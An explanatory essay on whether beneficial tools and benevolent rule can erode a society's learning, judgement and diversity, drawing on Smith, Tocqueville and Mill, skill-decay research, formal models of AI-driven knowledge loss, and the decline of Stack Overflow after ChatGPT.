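# Whether good results can weaken a society's learning, judgement and diversity over time

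## What does it mean for good results to weaken a society?

A policy, institution or technology can deliver the good it promises in a way that leaves a society less able to learn, judge or draw on a variety of approaches. The claim that this loss matters belongs to ethics and political philosophy, and it relies on findings from psychology, economics and the study of organisations. A classic version is John Stuart Mill's example of a good despot who governs so well that his subjects stop thinking about government. Many recent versions concern artificial intelligence (AI).

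The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah retells a smaller case from the sociologist Richard Sennett, about a Boston bakery. In the 1970s the bakers there judged by smell and sight when the bread was ready. By the 1990s their successors worked from a touch screen that showed each loaf as an icon, with its colour inferred from data. The bread was still good, but the workers knew they weren't really bakers any more.

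### Capacity, learning, judgement and diversity

A *societal capacity* is something a society can do, such as train experts or correct its own errors, as distinct from the results it enjoys at a given time. For example, two villages may both go a year without a fire, even if only one has a volunteer fire brigade and therefore the capacity to put fires out.

Driving gives everyday examples of all three capacities. *Learning* is how individuals and communities gain and pass on knowledge and skill. A newcomer who finds her own way around a city soon remembers its streets and can direct the next newcomer. *Judgement* is the ability to decide well where no rule settles the case, including when to distrust advice. A driver uses it when she sees water across the road her satnav recommends and turns round. *Diversity* is the variety of ideas, methods and ways of life that a society can draw on. Drivers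 who know different roads to the same town have some of it, so one blocked road will not stop them all.

Satellite navigation works well but may still weaken these capacities. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites studies that associate its habitual use with a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers. Services that give many drivers the same advice also concentrate traffic on the same roads.

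### The argument in five premises

1. The results are good.
2. Producing them this way reduces the practice, effort or variety that maintains a capacity.
3. The capacity decays without upkeep.
4. The society still needs the capacity, or the capacity is valuable in itself.
5. No one has enough reason to maintain it.

If all five premises hold, the society will probably lose something that matters while its results look fine, and that loss counts against the arrangement. The premises don't establish whether the loss outweighs the benefit.

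The argument takes as given that the results are good (premise 1), which is partly a measurement and partly a value judgement. Social Europe's *AI's real danger is what it does well* accepts that an AI assistant saved each of 20,000 British civil servants about 26 minutes a day in a government trial. It warns that employers will then cut the junior posts in which people learn to judge. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, goes further and assumes an AI system that carries out every specified task flawlessly. Yao argues that people would still have to decide which goals the system should serve and answer for the outcome, and that they need practice to do either. Yao presents this as a normative analysis and does not measure learning loss.

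Premise 2, that the arrangement cuts practice, effort or variety, is an empirical claim and is sometimes false. Calculators are the standard counterexample. Two meta-analyses, pooling 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares these findings with newer evidence of harm from generative AI and treats the question as open.

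Decay without upkeep (premise 3) is also an empirical claim, and for individuals the evidence is strong. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on skills that involve bodily movement. Without use, people lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, also found substantial loss across 53 articles. But some skills hardly fade, and the argument fails for those. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model workers who put in less effort as their tools improve, and so learn less. In the model, better tools can lower long-run output, but only if skill decays fast enough. As the decay rate approaches zero, nearly everyone reaches the highest skill level and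 the fall in output disappears.

None of these studies measures how well a whole society retains knowledge. A society also loses knowledge when people retire or die, but it can preserve knowledge through books, schools and a few specialists.

Premise 4 joins a forecast and a purely evaluative claim. The forecast is that a society will still need a capacity. Many such forecasts would have been wrong: most people no longer grind grain or calculate with logarithm tables, as Yao points out, and manage well enough. But Yao warns against inferring from "this task is obsolete" that "the practice that formed the capacity is obsolete". Even if nobody needs a student's essay as a product, writing it still teaches the student what counts as evidence. The evaluative claim is that a capacity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake and not for what it brings about. Testing the bread therefore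 could not show whether the Boston bakers lost something with final value.

Premise 5, that there is not enough reason for upkeep, is mostly a claim about incentives, so evidence bears on it. "Enough" is judged against what the upkeep would be worth to everyone it affects. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Part of the problem is what economists call an *externality*, an effect of a choice on others that the chooser has no private reason to count. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) gives the example of a population that can check what AI systems produce. Everyone benefits from living in one, but each person who gives up practice counts only the future value of her own skill. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar gap between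 private learning and shared knowledge.

Differences in time horizon can have the same effect inside a single firm. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) compares a manager who expects to stay three years with a worker who plans a ten-year career. In its numerical illustration, the manager, who will leave before most of the harm occurs, sets the worker's use of AI nearly twice as high as the worker would, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential instead of 0.86.

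### Three neighbouring complaints

Critics of a technology often say that its benefit is fake. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt that tasks took less time with AI help because the tasks took less effort. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they were faster. Better tools would resolve this criticism but not the concern that people lose capacity. They may strengthen that concern, since people have less reason to practise when the help is reliable. Rohde combines the two criticisms, using *masking* for the mistake of reading plausible output as proof that a tool has replaced human capability, and *erosion* for the later decline in the people and apprenticeships that sustained that capability.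 Erosion could also follow from a tool that did everything its makers promised.

Another complaint is that the benefits are shared unfairly. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* explicitly separates the familiar worries about AI and inequality, which are about who can use the tools and whose jobs disappear, from its own concern, which is how people become experts in the first place. A society could divide the gains from a tool equally and still stop producing experts.

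A loss of capacity is harder to distinguish from an ordinary side effect. A factory that makes good shoes and pollutes a river has a serious side effect, but it could clean up the river and go on making shoes in the same way. A loss of capacity often comes from the effort a method saves, which is also what makes the method attractive. It also damages what people need to produce later results or notice that something has gone wrong. Checks on present quality can miss this loss. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes AI systems that appear accurate, fair and supervised but still weaken the conditions under which people become able to make consequential choices. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in how developers train chatbots. Users' ratings reflect quicker work and a lighter mental load,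 but reveal little about whether the users' own abilities are growing or shrinking. Someone could reasonably call all this a side effect with a long delay, but the delay would still need explaining.

### Stocks and flows

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a moment, like the water in a bath. A *flow* is what comes in or goes out over time, like the water from the tap or down the drain. Skill is a stock that grows with practice, shrinks through forgetting and retirement, and holds steady when gains and losses match. The benefits people enjoy each year are a flow, and they can stay high long after practice has begun to decline.

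Repenning and Sterman based their account of factories on this difference, after more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. A supervisor who skips scheduled maintenance gains running time at once. For a "grace period," output rises and costs fall. Then the machines wear, yields drop, and the supervisor, now behind target, has even less time for maintenance. In their simulation, extra work at the expense of improvement raises performance before lowering it. *The Capability Trap* proposes the same explanation for the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and for troubles in American health care.

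### A worked example

Suppose the members of a craft have a combined skill stock of 100. Each year they lose 5% of it and gain 5 through practice, so it stays at 100. Their annual output equals their skill stock, so it is also 100.

A new tool multiplies output by 1.25. It also takes over part of the work from which people used to learn, so that practice now adds only 3 a year. In the first year the stock loses 5, gains 3 and falls to 98. It goes on falling until the yearly loss has shrunk to 3, which happens at a stock of 60, because 5% of 60 is 3. The distance from that resting point is 40 at the start and shrinks by 5% a year, so after *n* years

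stock = 60 + 40 × 0.95^*n*

and output is 1.25 times as much.

| Years since the tool arrived | Skill stock | Output with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 125.0 |
| 5 | 91.0 | 113.7 |
| 10 | 83.9 | 104.9 |
| 13 | 80.5 | 100.7 |
| 14 | 79.5 | 99.4 |
| 20 | 74.3 | 92.9 |
| In the long run | 60.0 | 75.0 |

Output stays above its old level of 100 through year 13, so anyone who compares the two will correctly conclude that the tool has helped. Output falls below 100 in year 14 and drifts towards 75. *Unaided performance*, which is how well people do a task without their usual help, declines from the first year. In year 10 the craft produces almost 105 with the tool but could produce only 84 without it. Whether the good years make up for the later ones depends on how much weight the later years are given.

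A long-run loss is not inevitable, even on these assumptions. If practice still added 4 a year, skill would settle at 80 and output at 100. A tool that multiplied output by more than five thirds would keep the craft's output above its old level permanently, even with skill at 60. Caosun and Aral find the same path in their fuller model for one class of uses: output jumps, stays above the old level for a time and then falls below it. They describe the final shortfall as typically small, so the drop to 75 in this example is larger than usual.

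The example is also mild in one respect, because skill declines smoothly and can recover just as smoothly. If practitioners gave up the tool and practice returned to 5, half of the lost skill would come back in about 14 years. Real declines may have thresholds. Repenning and Henderson model firms that cut long-term investment to protect short-term earnings. They find few lasting consequences while a firm's capability is well above a tipping point, but an accelerating decline below it.

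Lambiotte's model shows how people can get stuck relying on AI. Workers copy more successful peers, and their skill grows when they work unaided and shrinks when they rely on AI. If a full expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts the tool only when work done with it is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on the tool and has lost the skill, they keep using the tool as long as that work is worth more than about 0.32, at the model's default settings. Anyone who gives up the tool starts again with almost no skill, and is likely to go back to it before relearning enough for others to copy them.

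If the tool in the example instead produced 125 a year whatever its users knew, skill would still sink towards 60 by the same formula, but output would stay at 125 in year 14 and every later year. The fall in output therefore depended on the assumption that people's results still draw on their skill after they adopt the tool. Caosun and Aral build this into their model by splitting a tool's contribution into a part that is the same for every user and a part that grows with the user's expertise. They give data entry and templated letters as examples of work that a firm benefits from automating fully, and entry-level financial analysis with AI drafting as an example of work where long-run output suffers. Where output stays at 125, the decline in skill from 100 to 60 matters only if the society needs the skill for something else, such as carrying on when the tool breaks down, or if the skill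 is worth having for its own sake.

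## What did Smith, Tocqueville and Mill argue?

An early version of the argument appears in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus his invention, writing, and promises that it will improve the Egyptians' memories. Thamus replies that it will do the opposite, because people who trust written marks will stop practising their memory and will seem to know a great deal while knowing little.

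Thamus claims that people practise less when they have help, and that an ability fades without practice. But he doesn't accept that writing works as promised, and he considers only what individuals can remember, not what a community can keep in books. Adam Smith, Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill accepted that the results were good and asked how those results would affect a whole society.

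### Smith on the division of labour

Smith, a Scottish philosopher and economist, thought that nations grow rich mainly through specialisation, which he called the division of labour. *Of The Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a workshop where ten men split pin-making into separate operations, such as drawing the wire, cutting it and sharpening the point. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or about 4,800 each, whereas none of them could have made 20 a day working alone and untrained.

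Much later, in a passage on the education of workers in Book V, Smith argues that most people's jobs shape their minds. Someone who repeats one or two operations all his life meets no difficulties, so he "has no occasion to exert his understanding". He loses the habit of doing so and becomes "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be. He can't judge many of the ordinary duties of private life, let alone the interests of his country.

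Smith compares this worker with people in societies then called barbarous, who lived by hunting, herding or simple farming. Their varied work forced them to keep inventing ways round problems, and almost everyone could judge whether a chief ruled well, but no one's understanding was far better than anyone else's. In a commercial society, each worker's tasks vary little, but the variety of occupations is almost endless. A few people with the leisure to study and compare them develop exceptional minds. The society gains diversity and a small group gains learning, while most people lose judgement.

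Smith also explains why nobody prevents the loss. Labourers can barely afford to feed their children, who start work as soon as they are able, and adults have little time to think after work and even less inclination. Yet the loss affects others, because a free government depends on the public's judgement of its conduct. Smith adds that the state should care about workers' minds even if it gained nothing from educating them, so he treats the ability to think as valuable in itself as well as useful.

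### Did Smith contradict himself?

In Book I, Smith seems to take a different view of workers' minds. He claims that ordinary workmen invented many of the machines in specialised trades, because a person who concentrates on one operation finds easier ways of doing it. His example is a boy who had to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine. The boy tied a string from the valve to another part of the machine so that the engine would work the valve and he could go and play.

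West (1964), in *Adam Smith's Two Views on the Division of Labour*, finds a contradiction in *The Wealth of Nations*. Smith writes in Book I that workers are "slothful and lazy" without the division of labour, but argues in Book V that it makes them stupid and ignorant. West finds both views in lectures Smith gave in the early 1760s, so Smith had not simply changed his mind. West suspects that Smith, outraged by the apathetic crowds in growing towns, blamed specialised work for a condition that had many causes.

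Rosenberg (1965), in *Adam Smith on the Division of Labour*, replied that the two books fit together because Smith ranked inventions by the understanding they require. A boy bored with a valve can find a small improvement without any breadth of understanding. Smith thought that a cogwheel probably took a skilled millwright, and that the steam engine took a "philosopher", someone whose trade is to observe everything and combine distant ideas. On this reading, specialisation sharpens workers' attention to small improvements but makes them unfit for large ones, and it creates a separate class of people who can make the large ones. The creativity of society as a whole therefore grows while that of the labouring poor declines. The economist Murray Rothbard, in the Mises Institute's *The Rothbard Reader*, still calls the contradiction "mischievous".

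Rosenberg's reading explains more of the text, because Smith lists machine makers and philosophers among the inventors in Book I. The two books still conflict somewhat, since Smith says in Book V that the worker has no occasion to invent, but describes such an occasion in Book I.

The reading also separates what a society's ablest members can do from what most of its members can do. People might mean either by a society's capacity. A society can leave invention to a few specialists and share the results, but it can't so easily leave political judgement to a few if everyone helps to choose the government.

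### Schools and Smith's prediction

Smith thought this decline would follow in every commercial society "unless government takes some pains to prevent it". His remedy was schooling. The public could open a small school in every parish, at fees a labourer could afford, to teach reading, writing and arithmetic, with some geometry and mechanics instead of scraps of Latin. It could also give prizes and require everyone to take an examination before entering a trade. He noted that Scotland's parish schools had already taught almost all the common people to read.

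Scholars disagree about how much of this Smith wanted the state to pay for. He held that the public should pay only part of a teacher's wage, since a teacher with a guaranteed salary would soon neglect the work. Otteson (2023), in *Adam Smith on Public Provision of Education*, reviews many writers who count Smith as a supporter of public education, but argues that he finally leaned towards private provision. Smith did remark that those who benefit directly might pay the whole cost "even with some advantage". Otteson also finds the remedy underwhelming, understandably, since a few years of primary school have to offset a lifetime of repetitive work. Karl Marx had made the same complaint when he called Smith's proposals "homoeopathic doses".

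Smith was largely right about how work would change. *Human capital formation from occupations* (De Pleijt and Weisdorf, 2017) finds that the share of unskilled workers in England rose from 20% in the late sixteenth century to nearly 40% in the early nineteenth. It finds the same trend in farming, which Smith had expected to escape the worst because farm tasks change with the seasons. VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution* reports that places with more steam engines per person had larger shares of engineers and other highly skilled mechanical workers, but that primary schooling and literacy there were no better, and on some measures worse. This resembles the split Rosenberg describes, in which skill rises at the top but not below.

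Smith's prediction about minds is harder to test. By 1914 almost all English brides and grooms could sign their names, including miners and textile workers, whose literacy had lagged badly in the early decades of industry. This is consistent with what he predicted, because he expected decline only if government did nothing, and Parliament had by then made schooling compulsory. But it supports him only weakly, because nobody knows what would have happened without the schools.

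Evidence from before the state intervened is more directly relevant to the prediction. In *The expansion of basic education during 'deskilling' technological change*, Henderson (2025) argues that basic education grew in England and Wales between about 1780 and 1830, before Parliament made its first grant to schools in 1833. Historians had seen little growth because they relied on signatures in marriage registers, which miss the many children who learned to read but never to write. Henderson argues that signatures probably understate learning most in industrial districts. He proposes measuring age heaping instead, the tendency of people with weak numeracy to round their ages to figures such as 30 or 40. If he is right, simpler work did not lead to general ignorance even where government did little to prevent it.

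But judgement is different from reading and counting. Smith's student John Millar, whom West quotes, expected the pin-maker to have more "book learning" than the peasant and still be worse at handling an unexpected emergency. Literacy figures count against Smith's claim that repetitive work makes people ignorant. They can't settle whether Millar was right, or whether such work makes people poor judges of unfamiliar matters, as Smith also claimed.

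### Tocqueville's protective government

Tocqueville, a French politician and writer who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, thought that a kind of government could have a similar effect to the kind of work Smith blamed. In the second volume of *Democracy in America*, published in 1840, he asks what sort of despotism democratic nations should fear. He imagines rulers who are "guardians" rather than tyrants, and a central power that provides for people's security, supplies their needs, arranges their pleasures and directs their industry, until it spares them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

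Tocqueville describes a government that manages its citizens' affairs as a parent would, but keeps them in permanent childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. They don't resent it. The government rarely forces anyone to act, but it covers society with small, uniform rules, so people have fewer occasions to use their own will and gradually lose the ability to use it.

Tocqueville doesn't think elections solve the problem. Citizens console themselves that they chose their guardians, but they stop being dependent only long enough to choose a master. Choosing a ruler every few years doesn't give them enough practice to keep up the habit of deciding. He concludes that freedom may be more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because small matters come up every day. He expects people who have stopped governing themselves in small things to eventually use the one power they kept,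 choosing their rulers, badly too.

Tocqueville thought democratic nations needed an active central power, and proposed to balance it with local bodies of private citizens, voluntary associations, a free press and independent courts.

Tocqueville said that what he was forecasting had no precedent, so he had no example to offer as proof. Many states have since taken on pensions, health care and detailed regulation, and their citizens still protest and vote governments out. That counts against the idea that protection alone makes people passive. However, most of those countries also kept local councils, associations, a free press and courts, so they never tried protective government without the safeguards he recommended.

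### Mill's good despot

Mill, an English philosopher who had reviewed both volumes of Tocqueville's book, gave the argument its fullest form in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He begins with the common saying that despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if a country could be sure of a good despot. The usual reply is that no country can be sure of one. Mill agrees that the job is nearly impossible, since the ruler would have to follow every branch of administration in every district, or find all the people who could do it for him. But for the sake of argument he assumes good laws, fair courts, light taxes and able officials, and asks, "What sort of human beings can be formed under such a regimen?"

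Mill's answer starts from the idea that people develop their faculties by using them. He applies this to feelings as well as intelligence. "The food of feeling is action", he writes, and a person with nothing to do for his country will not care about it. A despot's subjects take no part in decisions about their common affairs, so they don't develop the abilities and loyalties that taking part would exercise.

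Mill argues that very few people under a despot would take the trouble to think hard about politics when their thoughts could have no practical effect, or to prepare for posts they would never hold. A moderate despot may accept suggestions, but only from people whose ability he already recognises. Mill allows that some scholars would study for pleasure, officials would learn the maxims of administration, and the state might train excellent soldiers. But the general public would know about government only as people know about a craft when they "have never handled a tool".

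Private life would still give them some practice, since everyone has a living to earn and a household to run. Mill thinks this practice is too narrow, because most work is routine and doesn't turn a person's thoughts beyond himself and his family. He contrasts people who have only copied documents or served behind a counter with those who have sat on a jury or held a parish office. A juror has to weigh interests that are not his own and apply a rule other than his own preference, usually alongside people with more experience of this. Mill credits the popular courts and assembly of ancient Athens with the same effect on a far larger scale.

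Finally, Mill argues that such a people can't keep their good government. They accept bad results as "visitations of Nature", focus on private comfort, and within a few generations decline or fall to a conqueror. In Rome, he says, the mild rule of Augustus, the first emperor, "prepared the Romans for Tiberius", his harsher successor, because after nearly two generations of mild rule they no longer had the spirit to rebel.

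Mill therefore concludes that in a country that is at all advanced, a good despotism does more harm than a bad one. A bad despot may leave people alone once he has satisfied his own wants, but a good one "insists on doing them good" by running their affairs better than they know how to. Mill's example is Colbert, Louis XIV's minister, whose regulations tied French manufacturers to fixed processes.

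A wiser despot might try to keep the benefits and avoid the damage by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill thinks this arrangement would be unstable, because a public opinion would form and sooner or later the majority would oppose the ruler. If he gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he crushed the opposition, he would be an ordinary despot again, and if he did neither, he would face a lasting conflict that he was bound to lose. Education leads to the same result, because people who learn to think will want control of their own actions. Mill's example is that Jesuits had educated the leading French philosophers of the eighteenth century.

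Part of the argument doesn't depend on a prediction of decline. Mill calls the improvement of the people themselves the "principal element" of good government, so a despot who perfects the administration still neglects most of what government is for. A reader who values government only for the security and prosperity it brings will not accept this, and for that reader the argument depends entirely on that prediction. Mill also had other reasons to resist benevolent control, including the defence of individuality and the limits on government interference that he set out in *On Liberty* (1859).

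### Which of Mill's steps are psychology and which are history?

The idea that faculties grow through use is a psychological claim, and research on skill decay supports it for particular skills, such as those that involve bodily movement. Mill's argument depends on the broader claim that jury service improves a person's judgement in general, beyond teaching him how a court works, and that exclusion from public business weakens it. His evidence is the quality of the speeches that Athenian orators thought suitable for ordinary citizens. This evidence is weak because those citizens were a minority in a city that excluded women, slaves and resident foreigners, and because the surviving speeches are the ones that later readers thought worth copying.

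Mill's psychological claim that few people think hard without some prospect of influence also applies to democracies. In a country of millions, one vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen has little prospect of changing national policy by thinking hard about it. Mill and Tocqueville can answer that a single person's view does count on a jury or a local council. But then people's judgement depends on how often they make decisions that matter, and only indirectly on whether they live in a democracy or a despotism. A democracy that gave its citizens few such decisions would have the same fault as a good despotism. Some people do think hard with no prospect of influence, such as dissidents who write in secret under censorship, though Mill could count them among his few exceptions.

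Private life demands more of people in some societies than in others, so this step in Mill's argument reflects his time as much as human nature. Someone who runs a union branch or a sports club has to weigh other people's interests without holding public office. More schooling and more varied work would also weaken the step. A defender of Mill could reply that a despot's subjects can organise such bodies only as far as he allows.

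The weakest step is the historical claim that good government won't last. Elsewhere in the chapter Mill compares free states with despotisms of the same period, such as the Greek cities with the provinces of the Persian empire, and finds the free states more prosperous and better governed. But he doesn't claim that those despots governed well, so the comparison can't show that good government decays under a good despot. He illustrates that decay with Rome. But the Roman Republic had given its citizens long practice in public affairs, and it still collapsed into civil war before Augustus took power. The emperors also didn't manage everything for their subjects. Tocqueville, writing two decades before Mill, observed that most provinces had separate administrations and that the empire was full of "powerful and active municipalities". By that account, many of the emperors' subjects kept the practice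 Mill thought they had lost. His claim that the Romans would otherwise have rebelled against Tiberius is a guess, and it leaves out the professional army that Tiberius inherited.

If the historical step fails, the despot's subjects may stay well governed for a very long time. Mill's case then depends on the value of the abilities they never develop.

### Where Mill accepted despotism

Mill made an exception for temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency. He said free nations had sometimes chosen it when milder measures could not solve their troubles. Even then, Mill thought the dictator must use all his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from freedom, as the Greek lawgivers Solon and Pittacus did.

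Mill's other exception was much larger. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he accepted despotic rule, including rule by foreigners, over peoples he ranked as less advanced. For some of them, he wrote, "a vigorous despotism" was the best training for a higher civilisation. He compared such rule to leading-strings, the straps that hold up a small child, and approved of it only to teach a people to walk alone. Tocqueville had used the same image for citizens who accept dependence because they elect their guardians.

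Mill's ranking rests on crude generalisations about national character. He calls "Orientals" the most envious of mankind and offers their moral tales as evidence. His exception also fits badly with his view that faculties grow through use, since a people under foreign officials would lose practice just as the English would under a good despot. Mill could answer that some habits, such as obedience to law, must come before self-government and that a firm ruler can teach them. But the rulers would then decide when the training is complete, and they have good reason to delay it. Mill himself thought that paternal governments in Egypt and China had raised their peoples to a certain level, after which progress stopped for lack of mental liberty.

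A reader can reject the ranking and still accept Mill's claims about practice and motive. His history depends more on the ranking, because he predicts that a free people under a good despot would relapse into what he calls "the Oriental state".

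## How can choices that help each person deplete what all depend on?

Mill's subjects lose practice in making decisions because a ruler decides for them. People can also deplete a shared capacity without a ruler, when each person freely chooses the help that suits them best.

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon tracing a rare fault in her company's software. She gets the software working again and learns what causes the fault. If she explains it publicly, everyone who meets it later can save an afternoon, but she isn't paid for that benefit to others, which is called a *learning externality*. People who work out their own problems add a little to what everyone knows, but they don't consider this benefit when deciding how much to learn, so they learn less than would be best for everyone, with or without AI. If an AI system can find the fault in a minute, the programmer and everyone else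 are right to use it, but fewer explanations appear as a result.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) compares this problem to the overuse of a shared resource, such as a common pasture. The incentives are similar, but using knowledge doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass. A community's knowledge runs down when the world changes and too few people update it.

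### A model of shared knowledge

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem that separates two kinds of knowledge. *General knowledge* is useful across a whole community, such as how a disease works. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns one person or case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The two are complements, so each is worth more when people also have the other. The authors assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless alone, because a doctor who has noted every symptom but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it. General knowledge may be worth something alone, since a doctor who understands the disease can offer basic treatment without a careful examination.

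A person's effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once. Someone who studies finance before investing her savings learns how much risk she can bear and adds slightly to what her community knows about investing. In the model, only the first motivates her, because her addition to the community's knowledge is too small to change her own results.

In the basic version of the model, an AI system gives each person context-specific knowledge about her own case but adds nothing to general knowledge. She then has less reason to make an effort, because she already has much of what it would have taught her. General knowledge gives people more reason to make an effort. For example, a doctor who understands a disease has more reason to examine the patient closely.

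Each generation in the model lasts one period, which could be as short as a year. People inherit the community's general knowledge, choose how much effort to make, receive the AI's advice and make their decisions. The community then pools the general knowledge they produced and passes it on.

### How the stock changes

The stock of general knowledge follows this rule:

X(t+1) = [Σ² + (X(t) + λIe)^(−1)]^(−1)

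- X(t) is the stock in period t. The authors measure it as *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate, so a larger X means less uncertainty.
- e is the effort each person makes.
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.
- λ is the general knowledge that each unit of effort yields.
- Σ² is the uncertainty that change in the world adds between one period and the next, for example through new diseases or new financial products.

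The rule adds the new contributions (λIe) to the old stock and takes the inverse to get the remaining uncertainty. It then adds Σ² and takes the inverse again to get the next stock. If the stock is 4, people contribute 4, and Σ² is 1/8, the total is 8, which leaves an uncertainty of 1/8. Change in the world adds another 1/8, raising the uncertainty to 1/4, so the next stock is 4 again. If people contributed only 2 in each period, the stock would settle at about 3.1. If they contributed nothing, it would fall to 2.7, then 2, then 1.6, and continue towards zero.

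In the model, knowledge declines only because the world changes, not because people forget, so a full library doesn't protect a community once its books are out of date. Where the world doesn't change, Σ² is zero and the stock of knowledge can never fall. The model therefore suits knowledge of software, markets or infections better than knowledge of arithmetic.

### How much effort people choose

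Each person increases her effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it gains her. In slightly simplified notation, that happens when

Δ × G(X) × k × g(s + ke + a) = e^(1/ε)

The left side is the gain from one more unit of effort, and the right side is its cost.

- Δ is the value of getting her own case right once she has the general part right.
- G(X) is her chance of getting the general part right. It is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4.
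- k is the precision about her own case that each unit of effort gives her.
- s + ke + a is her total precision about her own case. It combines what she knew beforehand (s), what she finds out (ke) and what the AI tells her (a).
- g is the increase in her chance of getting her own case right from one more unit of precision.
- ε is the *effort elasticity*, which measures how sharply people change their learning effort when its private reward changes.

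Extra precision soon stops helping much. Raising precision from 1 to 4 increases the chance of success from 68% to 95%, but raising it from 4 to 9 increases that chance only to 99.7%. A person with accurate AI advice therefore gains little by finding out more herself.

The elasticity, ε, determines how strongly she reacts. If the reward for effort halves, her effort falls to (1/2)^ε of its old level, which is 1/2 when ε is 1 and 1/32 when ε is 5.

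### What better advice does in the long run

More accurate advice lowers the long-run stock of general knowledge even in a community that is in no danger of getting stuck with none. The figures below come from solving both equations for an invented community with an elasticity of 1. Its stock without AI is 4, Σ² is 1/8, and Δ, k and s are all 1. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general part and her own case right.

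| Accuracy of AI advice (a) | Successful decisions at first | Successful decisions in the long run | Long-run stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 69% | 69% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 93% | 71% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 95% | 43% | 0.3 |

With advice of accuracy 8, the success rate rises from 69% to 95%, so anyone who refused the advice would do worse than their neighbours. But people now add almost nothing to the stock. For seven generations they decide at least as well as people did before AI, and from the eighth they do worse. In the long run they receive excellent advice about their own cases but understand too little to use it.

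In this example, long-run results are best when accuracy is near 2. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild assumption about how much people know beforehand, that long-run welfare (the value of decisions minus the cost of effort) rises with accuracy up to some point and then falls. That point can be zero, in which case any AI advice does harm in the long run. They therefore consider deliberately blurring AI advice. But their measure includes only the final resting state and ignores the seven good generations, so it can't settle how accurate a society should want its advice to be.

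### Why an elasticity of 4 matters

In that example, the stock of knowledge would recover from any level if people gave up the AI advice. This is true whenever the elasticity is below 4. Above 4, a community that has lost enough knowledge may not recover even if it gives up the advice.

The difference appears when the stock is very small. The effort *needed* to hold the stock steady then shrinks with the square of the stock, so if the stock falls to a hundredth, people can maintain it with a ten-thousandth of the effort. The effort people *choose* depends on their chance of getting the general part right, which shrinks with the square root of the stock, so the same fall reduces the reward for effort to a tenth. The table assumes that people were making just enough effort before the fall.

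| Effort elasticity | Effort people choose after the fall | Effort needed after the fall | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/10,000 | It grows |
| 4 | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | Borderline |
| 5 | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000 | It shrinks further |

When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the advice is. Up to a certain accuracy, the community's stock of knowledge can settle either at a high level or at zero, with a tipping point in between. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, so a smaller setback can push the community below it. Once the advice exceeds that accuracy, the stock falls to zero from any starting point. A slight improvement in the advice can therefore make the long-run stock drop abruptly.

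Better pooling of what people learn (a larger I) always raises both the long-run stock and long-run welfare, and it lets a community withstand more accurate advice. This protection grows slowly, because once the pool is large, each tenfold increase in I adds only about the same amount to the accuracy a community can withstand. The model also treats pooling as adding up independent findings, which leaves out the risk that one shared source makes everyone think alike.

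### Evidence from Stack Overflow

Acemoglu and colleagues' evidence on shared knowledge comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares it with four similar sites before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, whose users couldn't easily get ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics sites, whose questions ChatGPT answered badly at the time.

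Six months after the release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. That figure includes both questions and answers, although Kallel and El Louadi report it as a fall in questions. Averaged over the six months, posts fell by 15%. Questions alone fell by about 10%, but this result is only weakly significant.

Users' votes on new posts barely changed, so ChatGPT didn't simply replace the worst questions. People who had posted 1 to 100 times before cut their posting by just over a fifth, while posts by first-time users fell by about 8%. Posts about widely used programming languages tended to fall more, which fits the idea that people were turning to ChatGPT, since it had more text about those languages to learn from.

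The decline has since become almost total. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts from a public database: 207,169 questions in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026. The monthly count had fallen by nearly half before ChatGPT appeared, which many users blame on the site's harsh treatment of beginners. But it then fell by 99% in less than four years, so the earlier trend can't explain most of the later decline.

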